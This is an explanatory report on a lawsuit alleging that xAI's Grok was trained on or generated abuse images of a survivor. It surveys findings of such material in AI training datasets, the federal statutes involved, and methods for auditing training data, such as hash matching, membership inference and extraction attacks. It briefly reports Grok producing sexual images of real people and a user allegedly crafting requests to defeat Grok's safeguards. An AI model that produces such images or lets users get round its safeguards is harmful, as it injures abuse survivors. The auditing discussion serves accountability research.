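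NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies how companies report AI-related abuse material, that Amazon did not include the picture or its hash. The centre couldn't have discovered the false positives from the reports, because it had nothing to compare with its own list. It learned about them only in January 2026, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

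Amazon gave different explanations for the missing details. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company didn't have the necessary information "because of how this data is sourced", but didn't say how it was sourced. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC told Congress that an Amazon representative had said the company deliberately designed its systems not to collect or keep information about the content or the user. None of the 1.1 million reports was actionable when NCMEC made them available to police.

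By 22 April, Amazon had found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed images and passed them to NCMEC, so it could evidently trace part of its data. A developer that leaves an image's origin out of a report may still have records that someone could use to find it.

Amazon also used a separate account for its AI data reports so that they wouldn't make the rest of its reporting less effective, according to its statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC has since told Grassley that Amazon, xAI and the six other companies in the senator's inquiry have significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

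The early confusion misled people outside NCMEC. The form for reporting to the CyberTipline has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for several reasons. In the first half of 2025 NCMEC received 485,000 reports linked to AI, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. When Bloomberg's investigation appeared, Pfefferkorn pointed out that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. She described them all as known CSAM, then updated her post to add that many might not involve CSAM. Amazon's April figures showed that nearly all of them didn't.

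### What other companies have reported

Companies other than Amazon have also found suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in data gathered for AI. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data in 2025, excluding Amazon's. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives a revised total of more than 400,000 AI-related reports for that year, down from 1.5 million, but the 12,000 figure hasn't changed.

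These reports are hard to interpret. McNulty had told Bloomberg in January that companies other than Amazon sent AI-related reports in "really, really small volumes", which doesn't fit well with 12,000 unless she meant small compared with Amazon's. The companies themselves said the material came from training data, and NCMEC has not publicly identified the companies or the datasets, or said how many of the reports turned out to be correct.

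Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan training data and have reported potential CSAM they found there. Meta and Anthropic said they scan too, but Meta wouldn't comment on whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. The known cases all seem to point the same way, but they may not be representative because not every company that scans has announced a discovery.

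Bloomberg's article contains no comparable statement from xAI. Wifredo Fernández, xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, wrote to Grassley on the same day as Amazon did. Fernández (2026) wrote that xAI had already sent NCMEC more than 127,000 reports in 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. He described resubmitting fuller reports on 28,255 users and monitoring public interactions with Grok, but didn't mention scanning training data.

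That omission is only weak evidence that xAI didn't scan. NCMEC's published complaint about xAI was that its reports lacked information about users, so Fernández had reason to concentrate on those reports. NCMEC's complaint about Amazon, by contrast, expressly covered training data. xAI could also be one of the unnamed companies behind the 12,000 reports. If so, it had searched at least some of its data and found suspected CSAM there.

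### How the four cases compare

| | LAION-5B | NudeNet | Amazon | Jane Doe 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who looked? | Thiel, at Stanford | C3P | Amazon | C3P, at images on X |
| Did they have the data? | Yes, as public links | Yes | Yes, privately | No access reported |
| How did they search? | Hashes, classifiers and a search for similar pictures | Image matching and manual review | Loose hash matching, then human review | "Fingerprints" of known images, type not reported |
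| Did they identify victims? | None named publicly | Over 120 images of identified or known victims, none named | None named publicly | Yes, the plaintiff, under a pseudonym |
| Is a particular model tied to the data? | Early Stable Diffusion | Nudity classifiers | No, Amazon says it removed the images first | Grok, but only as an allegation |
| Has anyone confirmed the material was in the data? | Yes, outside bodies confirmed 1,008 entries | Yes, C3P itself | Amazon itself | No |

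Thiel, C3P and Amazon could each point to a file or link in a collection, so they didn't need a model's output to show that abuse material was present. It remained uncertain whether the material had affected a model. Jane Doe 1's lawyers instead have to infer what was in the training data from images of her that Grok allegedly produced, but a user's upload could also explain those images.

The people who ran the earlier searches also had little reason or freedom to identify the children in the pictures. Someone who matches a picture against a hash list may never learn the child's name, and child-protection bodies that do know it have to protect the victim's privacy. A particular survivor therefore can't learn from the LAION-5B and Amazon figures whether images of her were included.

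The NudeNet findings are the closest to the kind of evidence Jane Doe 1 needs, because C3P linked more than 120 images in that dataset to victims it already knew about. Her lawyers say C3P also recognised her in AI-generated images on X, so it could presumably search xAI's data for her known images, but there is no public sign that anyone has given it that data.

LAION-5B is the only earlier case in which developers trained an image generator on a collection containing known abuse images. It is a precedent for the general allegation that this can happen, although Thiel counted entries in the dataset, not pictures that Stable Diffusion had made of the victims. It isn't direct evidence about Grok. Ars Technica found no indication that xAI trained on LAION-5B, and neither C3P nor Amazon has connected its findings to xAI.

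Amazon says it collected 4,376 abuse images from the public web but did not train its models on any of them. Finding Jane Doe 1's images in xAI's files therefore would not be enough to prove that xAI trained Grok on them.

### The argument from base rates

People who have searched very large collections of web images have repeatedly found CSAM. xAI has trained on such collections, so its training data probably contained some too, which counts in Jane Doe 1's favour. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at the child-safety organisation Thorn, told Bloomberg much the same about anyone who gathers "a ton of the Internet". Thorn has an interest in companies looking for such material, because it provides them with tools for finding it, but the evidence supports him.

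The known cases somewhat overstate how regularly such material is found, because a search that finds nothing is rarely reported. The argument is also strongest for similar collections. LAION and Amazon both drew on the public web, and xAI gathers web pages with its own crawler, so all three could have collected some of the same pictures. xAI also used images from X for at least one model, and Thiel's known images came partly from mainstream social media.

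If xAI collected a billion images, and known CSAM was as common among them as confirmed entries were in LAION-5B (one in 5.8 million), it would have collected about 170 such images. At the rate in the Amazon example, which assumed five billion items, it would have collected nearly 900. CSAM as a whole is probably more common than either rate.

Filtering makes it less certain that xAI trained a model on such images. If xAI's filters caught 99% of the 170 images, one or two would remain on average, and the chance of at least one remaining would be about 82%. If they caught 99.9%, that chance would fall to about 16%. Uncatalogued images could also get through, so xAI has quite likely trained a model on some CSAM, though its filters could have made the amount very small.

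### From some abuse images to hers

The argument is much weaker for Jane Doe 1's claim, because her claim is about particular images. How much weaker depends on what proportion of the collected images show her and whether xAI checked its data against a hash list, neither of which is publicly known. The table continues the example of 170 known images, using invented proportions and treating each image as independent.

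| Share of the 170 images expected to show her | Chance that at least one enters training with no check | Chance if a hash check catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 16% | 0.2% |
| One in 100 | 82% | 1.7% |

The wide circulation of her images would make them more likely to appear in a training dataset, but they have been on hash lists for years, so a check against those lists would be unusually effective at catching them. If xAI ran no such check, the rate at which such material has been found in other datasets could support her claim quite strongly. If xAI ran a good one, that rate would give less support to her claim than to a similar claim by a survivor whose images had never been catalogued.

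It is unclear how common such checks were when xAI was building its first image model. Amazon filed 30,759 reports in 2024 from the account it set up for scanning AI data, according to Pfefferkorn. But Rust-Smith said in January 2026 that the big increase in companies asking Thorn for help cleaning datasets had come only in the past year. xAI released Aurora in December 2024, before most of that increase. This makes it more plausible that a developer skipped the check, but it does not show that xAI did.

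Base rates describe large web collections in general, so they also give no reason to think that images of Jane Doe 1 were used to train an image generator, such as Aurora or Grok Imagine, rather than the text-producing Grok 4.5.

The earlier cases are weakest as evidence of what xAI knew. Thiel published his findings a year before Aurora's release, and major news organisations covered them, so xAI's engineers almost certainly knew that web data might contain CSAM. xAI had much clearer warning than Stability AI did in 2022. But an engineer can know about the general risk without knowing that the company's data contains images of a particular survivor.

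## What must the plaintiff prove about training?

Jane Doe 1 could win her case without proving that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse. The federal statutes she is suing under don't mention training. They make it unlawful to knowingly produce, distribute, receive or possess child pornography, and a company could do all of that with pictures its model had edited for users. To win on the training allegation, her lawyers would have to show that xAI held copies of her images and knew what kind of material it had.

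### What the statutes cover

Masha's Law is section 2255 of Title 18, the main federal criminal code. A person can sue under it if she "while a minor, was a victim" of one of the listed federal crimes and suffered injury as a result. The list includes the child pornography crimes in section 2252A. A successful plaintiff recovers either her actual losses or liquidated damages of $150,000, a fixed sum she can claim without proving what she lost. The defendant also pays her legal costs, and the court can award punitive damages and issue injunctions. A plaintiff can sue even if no one has been convicted, because she only has to prove that the crime more likely than not took place.

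The Star gives a figure of at least $150,000 per violation, but the current wording contains neither "at least" nor "per violation". A person Grok depicted several times might therefore recover $150,000 only once. If 5,000 class members each received that amount, xAI would owe $750 million.

Section 2252A has its own civil remedy, in subsection (f). "Any person aggrieved" by the crimes can sue under it, and a court can award damages and injunctions, but the subsection sets no fixed sum. Hetzscholdt's post lists both remedies among the complaint's main claims.

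Section 2256 defines child pornography to include photographs of real abuse, such as the original images of Jane Doe 1, and pictures that someone "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. An adult counts as an identifiable minor if she is recognisable and someone used an image of her as a child to make the picture. Uploading such an image to Grok would clearly meet the second condition. If Grok had worked from text alone, Jane Doe 1's lawyers would have to argue that training a model on a picture counts as using it to make the model's later output.

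CyberScoop dates Masha's Law to 2018, but Congress passed it in 2006 and amended it in 2018.

| Year | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Created section 2255, with minimum damages of $50,000 |
| 1996 | Added section 2252A and the definition covering altered images of identifiable minors |
| 2003 | Added the civil remedy in section 2252A(f) |
| 2006 | Passed Masha's Law, which raised the minimum to $150,000 |
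| 2008 | Made it a separate crime to produce an altered image of an identifiable minor in order to distribute it |
| 2018 | Replaced the minimum with a choice between actual losses and a fixed $150,000 |
| 2022 | Abolished the time limit for suing under section 2255 |

The words "while a minor" could give xAI a defence, because Jane Doe 1 was an adult when Grok began making pictures. But in *Elden v. Nirvana* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court in San Jose, revived a suit by a man in a similar position, who sued over recent reissues of an album cover that showed him naked as a baby. The court reasoned that each republication could injure him again. That decision was about the time limit for suing, so it doesn't settle the point, and he later lost because a trial judge found that the cover wasn't child pornography. Subsection (f) of section 2252A doesn't contain the words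 "while a minor".

### Which claims depend on training

Accounts of the August complaint don't give the exact subsections. The March complaint by the Tennessee teenagers is a useful guide, because Lieff Cabraser divided its Masha's Law claims into separate counts for production, distribution and possession. None of that complaint's 13 counts mentions training in its heading. The table applies the same provisions to what Jane Doe 1 alleges.

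| What xAI allegedly did | Part of section 2252A | Could the claim stand if xAI never trained on her images? |
|---|---|---|
| Produced altered pictures of her, intending to distribute them | (a)(7) | Yes |
| Distributed pictures of her on X | (a)(2) and (a)(7) | Yes |
| Possessed users' uploads and Grok's pictures on its servers | (a)(5)(B) | Yes |
| Received and kept the original images in a dataset | (a)(2) and (a)(5)(B) | Yes, if copies were there |
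| Possessed a model that contains her images | (a)(5)(B) | No |

Training on a picture is not a separate crime under section 2252A, but xAI would have needed a copy to train on. If the company knowingly downloaded and kept one, it broke the law at that point, even if an engineer removed the file before training.

The best precedent for a suit based only on image editing is *Doe v. Boland*. In 2012 the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court upheld an award of $150,000 to each of two children against Boland, a lawyer who had altered innocent stock photographs of them to make courtroom exhibits. Boland chose and altered the photographs himself, without AI, whereas a Grok user chooses the picture and xAI's software alters it.

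The companies and the plaintiffs disagree about who the producer is when a user requests an image. Lieff Cabraser argues that the result is "the model's own creation", since the user controls none of the steps after writing the request. xAI blames the users. Even if a judge accepted the plaintiffs' view, the plaintiffs would still need to prove knowledge and an intent to distribute, which are hard to attribute to a company whose software makes millions of pictures that no employee sees.

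The training allegation could still help Jane Doe 1 against another defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from civil claims over what other people post. xAI could invoke it for pictures that users shared on X, but would have much more trouble doing so for a training dataset that its own staff assembled. Pictures made by Grok fall in between, because the user and xAI's model both contribute to them.

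### What xAI must have known

Each of these crimes requires knowledge. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that, under the closely related section 2252, a defendant must know that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. A developer that carelessly scraped a billion pictures and had no idea that some were CSAM would therefore not have knowingly possessed CSAM, even if it could easily have found out.

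Courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court described it as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness and negligence don't meet that standard.

Jane Doe 1's lawyers have a good argument that xAI knew its training data was likely to contain abuse images. By the time xAI released Aurora, its engineers had almost certainly heard about the abuse images found in LAION-5B. The company's reports to NCMEC show that it also learned that people were bringing abuse material into its own systems. If its engineers decided against a hash check because they expected matches, a jury could reasonably call that wilful blindness.

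xAI's best answer is that simply not running a check is an omission, and that the Supreme Court required deliberate steps. It could add that its filters for illegal content show an effort to keep such material out. It could also argue that knowing a large collection probably contains a few illegal pictures is different from knowing that one of them is there. The wording of section 2252A weakens that last argument somewhat. It covers any disk or other material "that contains an image of child pornography", so a defendant who knows that a disk contains such an image may not need to know which file it is.

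The plaintiff would have to prove that the material included an image of her, since otherwise she isn't the victim of that particular crime. She wouldn't have to prove that anyone at xAI knew her name. If an internal record showed that a file matched a catalogued image of her and that xAI then decided to keep it, that would prove both that the file showed her and that xAI knew it was abuse material. An engineer's general remark about dirty web data wouldn't establish either fact.

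This requirement matters more in her case than in some of the other Grok suits. The women suing over adult deepfakes claim negligence and defective design, Bloomberg Government reported. Lieff Cabraser included similar claims in the Tennessee suit. Those plaintiffs can argue that xAI should have filtered its data better. According to Hetzscholdt's post, Jane Doe 1 relies mainly on the federal statutes, under which poor filtering helps her only as evidence of knowledge.

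### Whether a dataset or a model contains the images

Possession normally requires both knowledge and control. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), the Ninth Circuit refused to count thousands of images that a browser had saved automatically on a man's computer, because he didn't know about the hidden files and couldn't access them. xAI could compare its crawler to that browser. The comparison is weak on control, since a developer deliberately stores pictures for later use and can open, copy or delete them, but it's stronger on knowledge, because people at the company may never have looked at the pictures.

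Congress also created a narrow defence for people who discover that they have such material. It applies to someone with fewer than three images who promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. A company that found one picture and reported it could use this defence, but a company that found hundreds, or kept the picture for training, could not.

It is less clear whether a trained model can itself contain an image. The definitions in section 2256 extend to stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". Jane Doe 1's lawyers could argue that a memorised picture fits those words, because the model's parameters are stored data and someone can retrieve the picture by typing a request. They could compare it to a compressed photograph, which is also stored as numbers until a program turns it into a picture.

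xAI could reply that a compressed file always yields the same photograph, while a model calculates a new picture from a request and usually from random noise as well. A model can also produce abusive pictures that were never in its training data. If the ability to produce a picture were enough, almost every capable image generator would "contain" child pornography, and Congress can hardly have meant that.

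Judges in copyright cases have disagreed about a similar issue, whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the photographs it was trained on. A week later, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were reproduced in their parameters. In 2024, Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California allowed artists to pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their work, leaving the technical facts for later. None of these decisions interprets section 2256, but they suggest that the plaintiff's argument is much stronger for a picture that Grok can reproduce nearly unchanged than for one that only slightly adjusted its parameters.

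She would also have to connect any copy in a dataset to an injury. The Supreme Court recognised in *Paroline v. United States* (2014) that people who possess abuse images add to the victims' suffering, partly because victims know that strangers are looking at the images. xAI could argue that a file processed only by machines had no such effect. Her lawyers could answer that learning that images of her abuse were used to build a commercial product is itself an injury, particularly if the product then made new images of her.

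### Whether the training claim could survive a motion to dismiss

A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a complaint before the parties exchange evidence. The judge disregards bare legal conclusions, assumes that the factual allegations are true, and decides whether they make the defendant's liability plausible. Under the Supreme Court's decisions in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a plausible claim must be more than possible but need not be probable. The plaintiff can allege the defendant's knowledge in general terms, but she must still allege facts that make it plausible.

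Plaintiffs often plead a fact "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but can't yet prove it. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), the Ninth Circuit accepted this where the facts are peculiarly within the defendant's possession and control, or where known facts make the inference plausible. The contents of a private training dataset clearly meet the first condition. It would be unreasonable to expect a survivor to name the file before xAI has had to disclose anything.

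Even if the training data is secret, Jane Doe 1 must give reasons for believing that it contained images of her abuse. The published accounts of the complaint include only indirect reasons, such as the wide circulation of her images and the pictures Grok allegedly made of her.

xAI's best authority is probably the Ninth Circuit's decision in *In re Century Aluminum* (2013). When only one of two competing explanations can be true and only one would make the defendant liable, a plaintiff needs facts that tend to rule out the innocent one. xAI could say that uploads explain every Grok picture of her. The complaint lends this some support, since it alleges that offenders in online forums discussed making AI-generated images of her. Her lawyers could reply that her images could have been both uploaded and used in training, and that xAI may be liable for the edited pictures even if they came from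 uploads.

xAI has experienced the difficulty of pleading hidden knowledge from the other side. It accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets through former xAI employees. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February with permission to amend it, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and had pointed only to eight employees who left at around the same time. She had apparently seen suspicious circumstances but no act by the defendant. The amended version failed in June because xAI still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025). Jane Doe 1 is in a somewhat better position because she alleges Grok's pictures of her as well as the circumstances, but those pictures are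 weak evidence of training.

Based on what has been published, the allegation that the images were in Grok's training data looks thinly supported, and a judge could reasonably rule either way on it. But the judge may not have to, because a motion to dismiss is usually aimed at whole legal claims. If the possession claim survived because of pictures that Grok made, the training allegation could remain in the case with it, and Jane Doe 1's lawyers could request evidence about the dataset. xAI would then have to object to that request as too broad or too speculative.

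### Where the case stands

According to Hetzscholdt's post, the court assigned the case to Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins and scheduled the first case-management conference for 25 November 2026. No reports have appeared of the conference or of a motion to dismiss or transfer the case. A magistrate judge can decide the whole case only if both sides consent. Otherwise the court reassigns it to a district judge, which often changes the timetable.

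xAI may try to move the case to Texas, as it has tried with other suits. X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024, as KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* reported. In the adult deepfake case, xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to enforce that clause and to pause the suit while related criminal proceedings continued. The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Another judge in the same district refused to send a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas because the user had not had clear notice of the terms, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*.

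Courts elsewhere have been more sympathetic to xAI. In July, a federal judge in New York declined to halt the transfer to Texas of a woman's suit over nude images made with Grok, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). But those disputes involve people who allegedly accepted the terms. Jane Doe 1's claims don't arise from anything she did on X or Grok, so a transfer based on the terms should be harder to justify. A request to pause her case could be more troublesome for her, since her complaint refers to criminal investigations involving images of her.

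Jane Doe 1's pseudonym is probably safer. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reported that in July a judge let the plaintiffs in the adult deepfake case stay anonymous because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable. Jane Doe 1 has at least as strong a reason to stay anonymous, since images of her abuse still circulate.

xAI's suits against users show how it is likely to defend the claims about Grok's pictures. Stanciuc described the July case against a South Carolina man as apparently the first that an AI company had brought against a user over what its own system produced. xAI accuses him of designing requests to defeat Grok's safeguards. It also relies on a clause in its terms under which, it says, he must cover what his victims' suits cost the company, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).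 That clause would matter most if a court held xAI liable to the victims, so the suit is a way of passing on the bill as well as the blame. It offers xAI little help with training, because users don't choose what goes into its datasets.

Silverman reported that Oregon's November suit rests on the state's trade practices law. Virginia's suit is similar, so neither is likely to settle how the federal statutes apply to Grok.

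### What a destruction order could cover

The Daily Journal describes an order that would require xAI to delete from its servers the CSAM that Grok allegedly generated. The plaintiff would not need to prove anything about training to get that order. A separate order to delete her original images from a training dataset would affect only future models. To affect a model that xAI had already trained, the court would have to order the company to withdraw it or train a replacement without the images.

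Both civil remedies let a judge issue injunctions, but neither mentions models. Before granting one, a judge normally considers whether money would be an adequate remedy, how much hardship the order would cause each side, and the public interest. Replacing a large image model could cost a great deal, and the new one might still be able to produce abusive pictures. xAI would therefore argue that better filters would protect the plaintiff more cheaply. Her strongest answer would be proof that the existing model can reproduce an image of her, because an order covering only files would leave that ability in place.

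US authorities have ordered companies to destroy models before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it built from users' pictures. In 2022 a federal court in the Northern District of California approved an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it collected from children without their parents' permission. Both companies settled, so no judge had to weigh their objections, and neither order involved a large image generator.

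In its 2025 settlement with book authors, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated copies of books it had downloaded, but it didn't have to destroy its models. Jane Doe 1 could obtain a similar order, limited to destroying any original images in xAI's possession, without proving that they had affected Grok. The court would need to time the order carefully, because those files would be the best evidence for her training claim until the case is over.

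## How could Grok's training data be checked?

The most direct test would compare the pictures xAI stored for training with hashes of the catalogued images of Jane Doe 1. Outsiders are unlikely to get those pictures, or good records of them, without a court order. Tests on the finished model require less from xAI but give much weaker evidence, and the most convincing of these tests would involve producing CSAM.

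### Scanning the stored pictures

NCMEC or C3P could supply the hashes of the known images. A program would then hash every stored picture and report the matches. It should use perceptual hashes as well as exact ones, because developers usually shrink or crop pictures before training. Some of the perceptual matches will be false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset contains 2 billion pictures and the software wrongly matches one in every 10 million, producing 200 false matches. If the dataset also contains 20 real copies and the software finds 18 of them, it will report 218 matches, of which 92% are wrong. Citing "218 matches" to a jury would badly mislead it, but trained reviewers could check all of them in a day or so.

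The threshold greatly affects the workload. If the software made false matches as often as Amazon's tool did in the earlier estimate (one in about 4,600 items), the same dataset would produce about 435,000 false matches. A search for one survivor's images should produce fewer, because it compares each picture with a much shorter list.

### What xAI must have kept

The search can only be as good as the material that survives.

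| What survives | What a search could find | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures as xAI downloaded them | Exact copies and many altered ones | Whether xAI trained on them |
| Resized training copies | Many close copies, by perceptual hash | What xAI removed earlier |
| A log of exact hashes | Unaltered copies | Altered copies |
| A log of web addresses | Addresses where C3P had found her images | What was at the address when xAI's crawler visited |
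| Training records without pictures | Which dataset went into which model | What the dataset contained |

LAION could check its dataset in 2024 because it had logged hashes the year before. If xAI also logged hashes of its training images, deleting the images would not have destroyed all the evidence.

A search that finds no matches is informative only about the datasets, copies and hashes it included. If xAI searched the final training set for Grok Imagine and found nothing, one of the images might still have been in Aurora's data, or in an earlier version of the same set that xAI later overwrote.

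Missing data would be hard to interpret, because companies delete old datasets for ordinary reasons such as storage costs. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the parties have similarly disputed why the company deleted datasets of pirated books. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sharply criticised OpenAI's legal arguments, according to *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets*. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if a party destroyed them to keep them from the other side.

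Records of what users did could also show whether someone uploaded a picture of Jane Doe 1. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's outputs, and Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order that June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). A similar order here would be awkward because some of the records would themselves be CSAM. The court would have to specify where xAI keeps them and who can open them.

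### Membership inference

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set out the basic method in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained one model to distinguish another model's responses to items in its training data from its responses to other items.

To check whether an image generator was trained on a particular picture, researchers often add noise to the picture and measure how accurately the model predicts that noise. Models tend to do slightly better on pictures they have trained on. But they also do well on simple pictures and on ones that resemble their training data, so accurate prediction alone is weak evidence that the model trained on the picture. The tester also needs to know how well the same model would have done without training on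 it.

A membership inference attack is a test of whether a model was trained on a particular item, such as a picture. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such tests cannot prove this for a large commercial model. A court would want a low false positive rate, meaning that the test would rarely give a positive result for a model that had not been trained on the picture. To measure that rate, someone would have to train new versions of the model without the picture, which is far too expensive. Outsiders couldn't do it even with enough money, because they don't know what else was in the data.

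Researchers usually estimate the test's false positive rate by trying it on pictures the model can't have been trained on, such as ones published after its training ended. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't work. First, newer pictures differ from older ones in other ways, so the test may be detecting age. This would be a serious problem for images that have circulated for about twenty years, since recent photographs come from different cameras. Second, one picture can be unusual. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of scoring well on a particular picture without having been trained on it, but scores badly on every other picture outside its training data. Trying the test on those other pictures would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when the rate for that particular picture is 50%.

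Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership inference tests often report that an item was in the training data when only a similar one was. They describe an investigator presenting such a result to a judge or jury, and the accused company discrediting it by showing how often the test makes that mistake. This objection is a little weaker against Jane Doe 1, who doesn't need to establish which image of her was in the data. But the similar image in the data could be an AI-generated picture of her that someone posted on X, or a lawful photograph.

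### What research in 2025 and 2026 has changed

Newer methods are better at this, but the 2024 argument remains unanswered. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) comes closest to the situation with Grok, because its method requires only the ability to use a model and is designed to detect pictures from the model's original training. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method had an AUC of 66.12%, which means it would rank a random training picture above a random picture from outside the training data about two times in three. Guessing would do so half the time.

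The paper also applies the method to three closed systems, DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, but outsiders have no full list of their training data to check the answers against. *DIME* (2026), which proposes another method, notes that outsiders cannot observe what a deployed model trained on, so researchers have to evaluate their methods in cases where they already know the answer.

Many of the other experiments use conditions that are easier than Grok's, or different from them:

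- *Noise as a Probe* (2026) gave Stable Diffusion extra training on small collections, in one case only 416 pictures of Pokémon. A model can go through a collection that small many times.
- *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), from October, also relies on small research datasets and extra training of Stable Diffusion 1.4.
- *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) tested ordinary Stable Diffusion models, but took its training pictures from LAION and the others from a different collection. A method could score well there partly by telling the two collections apart.

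Researchers now commonly report how many training items a method finds when it wrongly flags no more than 1% of items that weren't in the training data. That limit is strict for a research paper but loose for a lawsuit. If someone tested 10,000 images of a survivor and none had been in the training data, a method with a 1% error rate would flag about 100 of them.

Testing a set of pictures together may suit Jane Doe 1 better than testing each one separately, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* includes such experiments. This kind of test still needs a fair comparison set, which for her would mean similar images that xAI certainly did not use.

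Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. In one, the owner adds something random to the data before publishing it. If a news site gives an article a random nine-digit number, there are a billion possibilities, and a model that never saw the article has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking the right number first. A hidden watermark works similarly. Neither method can help with images that began circulating two decades ago without such a marker.

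The third kind is extraction, which Nasr and colleagues achieved with Stable Diffusion. In Jane Doe 1's case, it would mean getting Grok to produce a near copy of a catalogued image from a text prompt alone.

### Why the law restricts testing

Extracting such an image would create CSAM. Some forms of membership inference have the same problem, because they require the model to generate pictures similar to the one being tested. Others only measure how the model responds to the original image, but the tester must have a copy of it.

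US federal law doesn't protect companies or researchers who test whether a model can produce CSAM, as Mithani (2025) explained in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Arkansas and some other states make an exception for such testing, but those exceptions don't protect anyone from federal prosecution. David Rust-Smith of Thorn told Mithani that his organisation would do more of this research if it knew which parts were legally risky.

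Riana Pfefferkorn has called for a narrow federal safe harbour for testers, and repeated this after the Grok scandal in an opinion piece summarised by Newser. One danger is that an offender could pose as a tester. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the protection to a company's employees and contractors. OpenAI has asked for similar protection at state level in its *Child Protection Blueprint*. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute good-faith testers, as it did for computer security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise.

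Britain has gone further with section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets the government create a defence for people it authorises to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The BBC reported that those authorised could include technology firms and child-safety charities. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, announced the amendments in a November 2025 letter to Lord Davies, writing that the law at the time blocked companies from testing models for CSAM or exposed them to significant legal risk.

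The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations, and none are known to exist. Parliament must approve any regulations first, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, and they can include conditions, fees and fines. The defence would apply only to British offences, so it wouldn't cover a test in California. It also concerns what a model can produce, which reveals little about the model's training data.

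Congress appears to have passed nothing equivalent. The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) is closer to what Jane Doe 1 needs, because it concerns datasets. The bill would have a federal standards agency write a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in scraped data. Developers who followed it would get some protection from civil suits over that work, unless they were grossly negligent. The tracking site CongressDocket lists no action on the bill since its introduction in July 2025.

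Another bill, the Safe Cloud Storage Act, passed the Senate in May 2026. According to BillTrack50, it would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement. That might make secure storage easier to arrange, but the bill wouldn't authorise private researchers to test models. Copyright owners may get a more useful tool than survivors will, because the proposed TRAIN Act would let them use a subpoena to find out whether a developer trained on their works, according to Steptoe (2026).

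### Who may look at a match

Federal possession law has no general exception for lawyers, academics or expert witnesses, even when they are working on a court case. In *Doe v. Boland*, the court refused to exempt a lawyer on that basis.

Hash matching avoids much of this difficulty. British border officers already use it to scan phones and laptops for known CSAM. The scan takes about 15 seconds and alerts the officer to a match without displaying the picture, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. A scan of xAI's data could work the same way, with the program reporting only a file number and the hash it matched.

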